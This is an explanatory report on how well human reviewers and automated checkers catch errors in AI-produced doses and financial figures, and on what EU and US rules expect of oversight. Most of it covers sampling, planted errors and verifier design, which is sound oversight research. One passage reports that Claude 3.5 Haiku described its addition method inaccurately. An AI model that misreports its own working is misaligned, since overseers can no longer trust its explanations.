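In the teachers' experiment, the suggested mark affected grading more than its label did. The suggested mark was three points off, and the teachers' own marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, so roughly half to two-thirds of the error remained even though the teachers had the answer key. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring on the number shown. However, anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because no group graded the work without a suggested mark and some teachers commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account.

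Reviewers can't anchor on the model's number if they have to enter their own before seeing it. Vinas and colleagues note that systems could be designed this way, though they did not test it and most real systems show the AI's recommendation first. For the 80-year-old woman on enoxaparin, the software would hide the model's clearance of 33 until the pharmacist had entered a figure. If the pharmacist calculated 28, the software would then show both numbers and flag that they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off at 30.

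This method gives the reviewer a definite task instead of a vague instruction to review the output, but it also introduces the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time and the pharmacist 7% of the time, about the rate for nurses in the 2024 dosing study. If they never make the same mistake, their figures will differ in about 9% of cases (1 − 0.98 × 0.93). In about three-quarters of those cases, only the pharmacist will be wrong. These false alarms do little harm if the pharmacist then finds the mistake, but they take time, and a tired pharmacist may start to assume that the model is right whenever the two figures differ.

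Calculating first also takes as long as working without a model, so it makes most sense for a small number of dangerous decisions. A hospital might require it for doses of blood thinners and potassium but not for a routine discharge letter.

### When a better model makes the reviewer worse

As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors and may stop expecting them. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff who miss mistakes because the models are usually right.

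Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

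If the images were a model's outputs and the targets were errors, the catch rate would fall from 93% to 70%. But the residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review, would fall as well:

50% × (1 − 0.93) = 3.5%

1% × (1 − 0.70) = 0.3%

The errors became 50 times rarer, while the share that people missed grew about fourfold. In general, a better model leaves fewer errors after review as long as its error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises.

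Whether that holds depends on how good the reviewer was before. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the old model's errors left an error rate of 0.8% after review, so the new model leaves fewer errors even if the reviewer now catches nothing. But a reviewer who caught 95% left only 0.1%, and if that reviewer catches 70% of the new model's errors, the rate after review rises to 0.15%. A better model is therefore most likely to let more errors through where review used to work well.

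A better model can also let more errors through if people use it more. If it halves a company's residual error rate from 0.8% to 0.4% but leads the company to produce 3,000 outputs instead of 1,000, the number of errors that get through rises from eight to 12. The types of error may also change. The strongest spreadsheet agents made mostly errors of reading and judgement, which are harder to see than a blank cell, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even if they were just as attentive.

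Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and instead attributed most misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, shorter review sessions may help more than telling reviewers to search thoroughly.

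When targets are rare, people can become either less or more willing to report one. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper on identifying cancerous blood cells, cites research in which people became more willing as targets grew rarer. The direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. A reviewer who rarely sees a real error in ledger entries might therefore start flagging harmless rounding differences, which would raise the false alarm rate.

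### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tried making people wait before answering, splitting each display in two, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they hadn't looked at, but none of these helped. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

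Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 25 of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones, all containing a T, and circled the T after each answer. The other students got a block of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods helped students find more T's in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

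In further experiments, planted targets seemed to help because they made targets appear more common, and the feedback mattered little. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most at finding the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they were drawn to shapes resembling the planted letter and did not inspect more items.

Airports already do something similar. Their software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener right away if they find it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

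A hospital or an accounting firm could plant wrong numbers in a model's drafts in the same way. The letter experiments only roughly indicate how much this would improve detection, because reviewers can recognise a T by its shape, but a dose of 60 mg looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Planting could still direct their attention to a particular step. A pharmacist who has recently found three planted cases that left out the factor for women will probably check for it in the next case.

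Planted errors also let a firm measure its own reviewers, even if they don't make anyone more alert. Suppose a firm plants 50 errors among a reviewer's documents and the reviewer catches 30 of them, or 60%. If the reviewer also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total:

real errors missed = real errors found × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate = 12 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 8

With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the number of missed errors could be between 4 and 14. This estimate is imprecise, but a firm can learn more from it than from counting edits or signatures.

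The estimate is only as accurate as the planted errors are realistic. In the trial of children's discharge papers, clinicians caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. A firm that planted only impossible ages would conclude that its reviewers miss almost nothing. Firms should therefore plant several kinds of error, including missing steps and outdated inputs, and report a catch rate for each.

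Planting errors also has drawbacks. Reviewers spend time on mistakes that someone made on purpose, and a planted dose that reached a patient could seriously harm them. To prevent that, the software would have to hold back every document until the reviewer had finished and then automatically restore the original numbers.

### The cost of redoing a calculation

Many people don't check because checking uses up the time the model saved. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 24% of the 890 people who gave usable answers said they rarely or never check AI output, while about 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do. One respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results.

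About 11% of respondents said they check when something looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this rule may fail when an output contains only errors that are hard to detect. Silent numerical errors are hard to detect, so the warning applies to them. The answers are self-reported, from members of the public in 2025, and people may say they check more often than they do.

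Finding each error takes more work as errors become rarer. If a check takes two minutes and 1% of figures are wrong, a reviewer who never misses an error works for 200 minutes on average to find one. If 0.1% are wrong, it takes more than 33 hours, and few people will keep checking for that long without a good reason.

Whether they should depends on what an error costs. A check that always finds the error is worth making when

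error rate × loss per error > cost of one check

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2. If an error causes an average loss of $500, the check pays for itself only when more than 0.4% of figures are wrong. Cutting the check to 20 seconds lowers its cost to about 33 cents and the break-even error rate to about 0.07%. Making checks quicker can therefore do more than urging reviewers to be diligent, because quicker checks are worth doing even when errors are rarer.

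One way to speed it up is to show the source and the formula beside each number. For the woman on enoxaparin, the screen might read:

- Clearance: 33 mL/min
- Calculation: (140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.5)
- Factor for sex: none
- Creatinine: 1.5 mg/dL, from yesterday's blood test

A pharmacist could see in seconds that the factor for women is missing, and could tell from the last line if the creatinine result was a year old. The layout helps because it has a fixed place for each input, so an omission shows up as "none", while ordinary text would not mark it.

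Explanations in general may not help reviewers. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and some studies in which explanations made people rely on AI even more. In the kidney study, Hambrick and colleagues worried that a hurried reader would take equations as proof. An explanation can be persuasive even when the reader has no way to check it. A source and a formula give the reader something to compare with the chart, but they help only if the reader makes the comparison.

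The values shown to reviewers also have to be the ones that produced the answer. A model's own account of its working isn't enough to establish this. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding by the method taught in school, but it had used a different method. If ordinary software runs the calculation, it can display the inputs it used.

### Mistakes the reviewer shares with the model

A reviewer can redo the whole calculation and still agree with a wrong answer if an input is wrong. If the woman's chart lists her weight as 80 kg when she now weighs 60 kg, the model and the pharmacist will both calculate a dose for 80 kg. The matching doses will look like confirmation, although both are based on the same wrong weight.

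People tend to overlook the possibility that their errors and a model's share a cause. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated an AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. If a reviewer and a model are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If half of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as an outdated chart, both are wrong in about 5%. A reviewer who assumes independence in the second situation will be far too confident when the model agrees with them.

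The same radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their results, like those of the Dutch auditors who discounted good advice, suggest that making reviewers more suspicious does not always help.

Contextual information that the AI did not have did improve the radiologists' performance. This suggests that reviewers could catch more of the mistakes they share with a model if they had a different source from the one it used. For example, rereading the chart will not reveal that the woman's recorded weight is wrong, but a nurse who weighs her will find the error.

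An outdated formula or a wrong assumption is harder to catch. A physicist who always works with machines calibrated at the point under treatment might leave out the same correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, and adding a second physicist with the same experience wouldn't help. The second reviewer needs a different background or a different method, such as measuring the beam's dose instead of calculating it.

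### How much a sample can prove

An organisation that can't check every output can check a random sample. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot, authorised by the state of Utah, that tries this with real prescriptions. An AI prescribes acne treatment to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The company chose acne partly because the risk is low, and many of the AI's possible mistakes would be in the choice of treatment rather than in a number. But the arithmetic of sampling is the same for doses or ledger entries.

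ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed on to a person.

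To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cutoff for ruling a rate out. Ruling out rates above about 0.6% would take 500 prescriptions without an error, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

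These limits assume that the physicians catch every error. If together they catch only 60%, finding nothing in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, because they would find errors in only 3% of cases. Having two physicians review each case should help, as long as they don't miss the same errors. The company could test whether they do by planting errors.

The 95% agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and the long-run rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 11%. Agreement is also an unreliable measure of safety. A physician who approves everything without reading it agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so automation bias would make the pilot's results look better.

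Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI is wrong, either. Another pilot, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, uses Doctronic's AI to renew routine prescriptions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with its renewal decisions in 91% of cases, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's 95% target. Some of the first physicians may have been wrong, or some of the second ones may have deferred to the AI, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

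A third pilot, by the company Legion, has stricter rules. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A physician reviews each of the first 250 before the pharmacy receives the prescription. If physicians found no errors in any of the 1,250 cases, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.24%.

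In the acne pilot's last stage, sampling measures how often errors occur but stops few of them. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A 10% sample contains one of those 10 on average, and has about a 35% chance of containing none. Even if the physician recognises every error in the sample, she never sees about nine wrong prescriptions a month. Reviewers can correct those only if an error they find leads them to a common cause.

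The number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions in a month, the 10% sample has 20 cases, and finding no errors in them is compatible with an error rate as high as about 14%. At 20,000 prescriptions, the sample has 2,000 cases, and the highest compatible error rate falls to 0.15%. A fixed percentage therefore gives the weakest evidence when a service is small and new.

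Errors that affect only a small group are easy to miss. If the AI always mishandles a condition that 2% of patients have, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 patients will have it (0.98¹⁰⁰). Reviewing every side effect will reveal some of these errors, but only after a patient has been harmed, and a treatment that doesn't work may cause no side effects.

Reviewers can get more from the same effort by checking the cases where an error would change a decision. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on enoxaparin, and about 200 of them have a reported clearance within five units of the cut-off at 30. Recalculating clearance for those 200 would cover every case in which an error of up to five units could have changed the dose. A random sample of 200 would include only about a fifth of those cases. The targeted check would miss larger errors, such as a reported clearance of 60 for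 a patient whose true figure is 25, so the hospital would still need to check a smaller random sample of the rest.

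## Which checks can catch a wrong number without relying on a reader?

A hospital may have enough staff to recheck only 200 of its 1,000 enoxaparin patients, but software could recalculate creatinine clearance for all of them in seconds. Automatic checks apply the same rule to every patient, while a bored reviewer may miss errors. However, each check finds only the kinds of error it tests for, and some raise so many false alarms that people still have to do most of the checking.

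### Moving the calculation into software

With tool use, a model picks the inputs out of a patient's notes and fixed code computes the result. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, tested this on 1,100 questions from a corrected edition of MedCalc-Bench. Their system works in three steps:

1. It looks up a calculator's rules on medical reference sites and lists the inputs the calculator needs.
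2. GPT-5.5 writes a short program for the calculator, tries it on eight questions with known answers, and has up to four rounds to repair it.
3. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned for this job, reads each patient's notes and fills in the inputs, and the stored program computes the answer.

The system got 86.7% of the answers right. The same small model, fine-tuned to answer directly without the programs, got 69.5%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, without looking up the rules or testing its code, accuracy was 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from having the right rules, which fits Krohn-Grimberghe's finding that models lost more points to missing formulas than to poor arithmetic.

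Misread inputs caused 80 of the 146 wrong answers. One question was to calculate the HEART score of a 47-year-old man whose notes mentioned diabetes, high blood pressure and atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Qwen3-8B didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a score of 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so this error might not have changed his treatment.

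Other misreadings could change a dosing decision. For another patient in the study, an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kg and had a creatinine of 1.4, the program correctly calculated a clearance of 25.2. If the model had copied his weight as 58 kg, the program would have returned 30.5, which is correct for a man of that weight but puts this patient on the wrong side of the enoxaparin cut-off.

The other 66 errors came from the programs. One program, which converted doses between steroids, searched each drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". The shorter word is part of the longer one, so the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It recommended 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg, about 19% too little. Eight test questions chosen at random can easily miss a fault like this. It would affect every patient switching from hydrocortisone, but correcting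 one line of code would fix it for all of them.

The test used new patients but the same 55 calculators for which the system had built programs, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a new calculator. Zhong and colleagues also cite a separate test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and ran its own code for each question and scored 86.2%. Stored programs may not be more accurate than that, but a hospital can inspect all 55 once, while checking new code for every patient isn't feasible.

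### Tracing each figure to its source

Exact arithmetic would prevent few of the errors that financial agents make. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort 190 wrong answers from such agents by their earliest cause. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 145 of them (76%), and a wrong definition, formula or interpretation for 32. Only two were errors in arithmetic, sign or accounting totals. No person checked the sorting, but the pattern resembles that in the spreadsheet tests, where the strongest agents failed mainly by misreading.

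A program can catch some of these errors by comparing each figure with a stored original. In Proof-Carrying Numbers, the World Bank proposal by Solatorio, the software first retrieves a set of records, each with an identifier, a value, a unit, a place and a date. The model then writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number. Before the answer appears on screen, ordinary software looks up the record and compares the two values under a rule chosen in advance:

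- Exact: the values must be equal.
- Rounded: they must agree to a set number of decimal places.
- Alias: they must agree after a permitted change of scale, such as 5.7K for 5,700.
- Tolerance: they may differ by a set amount or percentage, whichever is larger, but only if the text includes a word such as "about".

A check with a tolerance of 0.1 or 2% would accept "about 5.8%" for a stored growth rate of 5.7%, because the difference of 0.1 is less than 2% of 5.7, which is 0.114. It would reject "about 6%" because the difference is 0.3.

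A number that passes gets a visible mark, and one that fails gets a warning. A number without an identifier appears with no mark, so readers should treat it as unchecked. The display software adds the marks, so a model can't produce one by writing a tick or the word "verified". Solatorio proves that under these rules a number can get a mark only if it matches a record.

The mark guarantees only that a number matches the record attached to it. A model might write a sentence about growth in 2024 but attach the 2023 record and copy its value correctly, and the number would still be marked. The record itself could also be wrong. A dose calculated for one patient may match no record, so it would be unmarked even if it were right. And if a model often omits identifiers, most of its numbers will be unmarked and readers may stop paying attention to the marks.

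*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 540 questions about US company filings. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of faulty claims contained a correctly copied figure with the wrong meaning, an error the paper calls "right number, wrong account". For example, when asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That figure was in the filing, but it was the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

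That range partly reflects the choice of questions. Of the 540 questions, 420 concerned shareholdings or executives' deferred pay, where a number's meaning depends on rules that don't appear beside it in the filing. For example, managers reported the value of their shareholdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that. The definition is also broad. It includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and it ignores scale when comparing digits, so a number that is a thousand times too large or too small still counts as a right number. A check that converted units before comparing values would catch some of these errors.

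A better tracing system compares what a figure means as well as its value. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags that give each figure's concept, period and unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check a model's answer. A language model first proposes which figures and formula the question requires. Software then fetches the filed figures and looks for the formula in the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the system would add research and development ($34,550 million) to selling, general and administrative costs ($27,601 million) and accept only $62,151 million, allowing for rounding. If it can't establish the figures or the formula, it gives no verdict.

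The researchers tested the checker on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong. On answers from Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 right and 87 wrong. The questions in that set came from the same tagged sums the checker relies on, which makes them a favourable test. On a broader set of 403 questions, it rejected 28 of GPT-5.5's right answers and gave no verdict on 80 questions. In one false rejection in the study, the checker had compared a correct 2025 answer with figures for 2026.

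Questions that need several steps of analysis are harder. Guan and colleagues built a checker that combines source tracing with fixed rules on dates, units and formulas. They compared it with a language-model judge on 357 answers to such questions.

| | Language-model judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 190 | 120 | 21 |
| Right answers accepted, of 167 | 155 | 69 |
| Right answers rejected, of 167 | 12 | 65 |

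FinVerify let through far fewer errors, but it accepted only 90 answers, and 21 of those were wrong. A person would have to deal with the other 267, three-quarters of the total. The comparison favours FinVerify because it had access to the underlying filing tables and the judge did not. The researchers also developed its rules from the same 190 wrong answers, so it might do worse on new ones.

### Limits, units and totals that must agree

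Some checks need no source document because they apply a fixed rule to the number itself. The simplest of these deterministic checks is a limit. Suppose a hospital's software blocks any enoxaparin dose above 2 mg per kilogram a day, the standard daily total. For the 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg, the limit is 120 mg. If a decimal slip turns her correct dose of 60 mg into 600 mg, the software blocks it. But if the model wrongly reports her creatinine clearance as 33 mL/min and recommends 120 mg, the software allows it, even though it is twice the correct dose.

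The hospital could add a stricter limit of 1 mg per kilogram for patients whose clearance is below 30. That would catch the double dose only if the software calculated her clearance from the chart. If the software used the model's figure of 33, it would apply the wrong limit. An upper limit also cannot catch doses that are too low, such as the one Copilot gave for ropivacaine.

Unit checks convert related figures to a common unit and compare them. One would have caught an error in Claude's meropenem answer for the two-year-old on dialysis. Claude gave an hourly rate of 13 to 17 mg per kilogram, which for a 10 kg child comes to 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, about ten times the daily dose it recommended. If Claude had then changed the rate to match the daily dose, the answer would have passed the check, although the daily dose was still far too low.

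Accounting has many relationships between numbers that software can check, but an entry in the wrong account can satisfy the main ones. If a model files a $9,000 advertising bill under rent, the ledger still balances, and profit is still right because both accounts are expenses. But rent is now overstated and advertising understated, each by $9,000, so a manager who uses the ledger to plan next year's advertising will start from the wrong figure. A rule that compared the rent account with the lease would catch the mistake, but someone has to write that rule and keep the lease amount up to date.

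*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested rules of this kind on annual accounts from 43 large US companies. Panda made 1,942 faulty versions of the accounts, each with one figure changed by 0.5% to more than 20%. A program with 15 rules, such as "net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement", caught 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms, as expected, because the clean accounts satisfied all 15 rules by design.

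At its strictest setting, the program caught small errors about as often as large ones, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure. It found every broken link between statements, but only 14% of inconsistencies from one year to the next.

Panda then doubled the number of rules to 30. The program caught every error, but it also flagged all 43 clean sets of accounts. One of the new rules required spending on equipment and buildings to equal all cash used for investing, but the two differ for any company that also bought another business that year. The accounts in the test didn't list such purchases separately, so the program couldn't allow for them.

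### A second model as checker

A language model might allow for what published accounts leave out. Panda gave 14 models a checklist of relationships to examine and the three main financial statements from 105 sets of accounts, of which 43 were clean and 62 had one altered figure.

| Checker | Errors caught | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
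| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. A checker that flags everything will catch every error, so its perfect catch rate is worthless. The share of alerts that point to a real error is

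genuine share = e × c ÷ (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of accounts that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. If 2% of 1,000 statements are wrong, a model with a perfect catch rate and a 95% false alarm rate flags all 20 wrong statements and 931 correct ones. Only 20 of its 951 alerts are genuine, about 2%. A person who follows up every alert saves almost no work, and one who learns to ignore the alerts gets no protection.

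The models' arithmetic was mostly sound. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 described real but harmless differences. For Cisco, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory and got $18.2 billion, while the accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference came from assets that the shortened accounts didn't list. A calculator would have found the same gap, so using one would not have prevented this false alarm.

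The checklist probably increased false alarms, because it listed simplified totals and may have encouraged models to treat the visible items as complete. A prompt that warned about missing items might lower the false alarm rate considerably, though Panda has not yet compared the two prompts across models. Newer models also need testing, since Claude Sonnet 4 had no false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model in the same line, flagged every clean set.

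Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how Panda made the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise show whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the rest, the model's catch rate fell to 79%, still with no false alarms. Real errors rarely leave stray decimals, so 79% is the more useful figure.

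Even with no false alarms in 43 clean accounts, the model's true false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. In 1,000 statements with 20 errors, it would then catch 16 errors and raise about 80 false alarms, so about one alert in six would be genuine. When 2% of statements are wrong, even a checker that catches every error needs a false alarm rate of about 2% or lower for half its alerts to be genuine. To be fairly confident that the rate is that low, a company would need to run the checker on about 150 clean statements without a false alarm.

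A checker has more chances to make mistakes in a longer document. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, including research reports and contracts, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors were simple, such as a date of 31 April, while others required reasoning, such as a claim of 10.9% growth when a later table showed 5.7%. Models had to identify both the faulty sentence and the type of error.

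GPT-4o did best among the models, with an F1 of 48%, compared with 64% for human reviewers. On the reasoning errors, it found more than the reviewers did (57% compared with 44%), but only 28% of its flags were right, compared with 85% of theirs. On the three longest types of document, such as bond prospectuses, no model's F1 exceeded 17%. The researchers ran the GPT models in May 2025, and GPT-4o had also written the planted errors, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. The difference in false alarms is more relevant to them, because Panda found the same weakness in newer models.

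A checker does better when it can compare a figure with its source, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when researchers let it look figures up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in an older test, described in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 financial statements together with the transactions behind them, and it correctly judged every statement in the sample as right or wrong. But it completed the whole audit, which included locating the error, citing the accounting standard and correcting the table, only 4% of the time. GPT-4 had also created the transactions and the errors, which may have made the mismatches easy for it to spot.

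### Whether two models make the same mistake

Using a second model to check the first adds little if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A model used to mark another model's answers tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

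Suppose a second model repeats 100 calculations that the first one got wrong, and gets 50 of them wrong too. If 60% of those 50 wrong answers match the first model's, 30 errors will appear to be confirmed. Two arithmetic slips would rarely produce the same wrong number, since there are far more possible numbers than options on a multiple-choice test. But errors of method can match, because two models that both leave out the radiotherapy correction will give the same wrong machine setting.

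Forecasts allow a comparison on questions whose answers are numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts each from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

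independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. Forecasts depend partly on events that nobody could foresee, so errors in doses or ledger entries may be less closely related.

A second review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. None of the material was clinical or financial.

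Agreement between models may be more useful for choosing a rule than for confirming an answer. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a small model that turns debt clauses into formulas, which software then uses to check other models' answers. The formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of wrong answers but also flagged about 5% of right ones. When the researchers kept only the clauses for which two such models produced provably equivalent formulas, the formulas flagged at most 0.8% of right answers and still caught at least 94.4% of wrong ones.

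Those clauses covered 89% of the questions. If 2% of 1,000 answers were wrong, the check would cover 890 answers and raise about 24 alerts, about 17 of them for actual errors. It would miss about one error in those 890, and a person would have to check the other 110 answers.

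## What do laws and regulators expect of the human reviewer?

The main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on a reviewer who understands the model, has time to check its output and feels free to overrule it. None of them requires a hospital, bank or software company to measure what share of the model's errors that reviewer catches. Utah comes closest by setting agreement targets in its prescribing pilots, but those targets don't measure the share of errors caught.

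### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
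- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The act's only specific remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers aware of it, but the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after their course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes an uneven division of responsibility between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. For example, a hospital decides how many drafts a pharmacist has to review in an hour, but the developer is responsible for making the pharmacist aware of automation bias.

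The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither the organisation nor the developer has to show that those people find errors. Developers must state how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the errors a bank's staff would stop.

The article requires a second reviewer only for matches from remote biometric systems, such as face recognition in a public place. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The article does not require a second check for a loan refusal or a drug dose.

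The high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary. It also covers emergency triage and decisions about who qualifies for public healthcare. Medical devices that need outside approval before sale, which can include dosing software, are high-risk under a separate part of the act.

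The list does not cover bookkeeping, company valuations or business loans, because its entry on credit concerns only individuals. Examples published by the European Commission narrow that entry further. Systems that only value collateral, such as a mortgaged house, do not count as high-risk, although an inflated valuation could lead a bank to lend too much.

Other systems are exempt from the high-risk rules partly because a person will check their output. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that tells a case handler facts about someone applying for healthcare benefits, such as the applicant's age, and a system that summarises medical reports for the same purpose. Both are exempt on the condition that the case handler reviews the information. If the benefit starts at 65 and the chatbot misreads an age of 67 as 57, the applicant's protection depends on the case handler noticing the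 error, which is hard because 57 is a plausible age.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. It cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14.

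The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### American medicine

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

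1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing it.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

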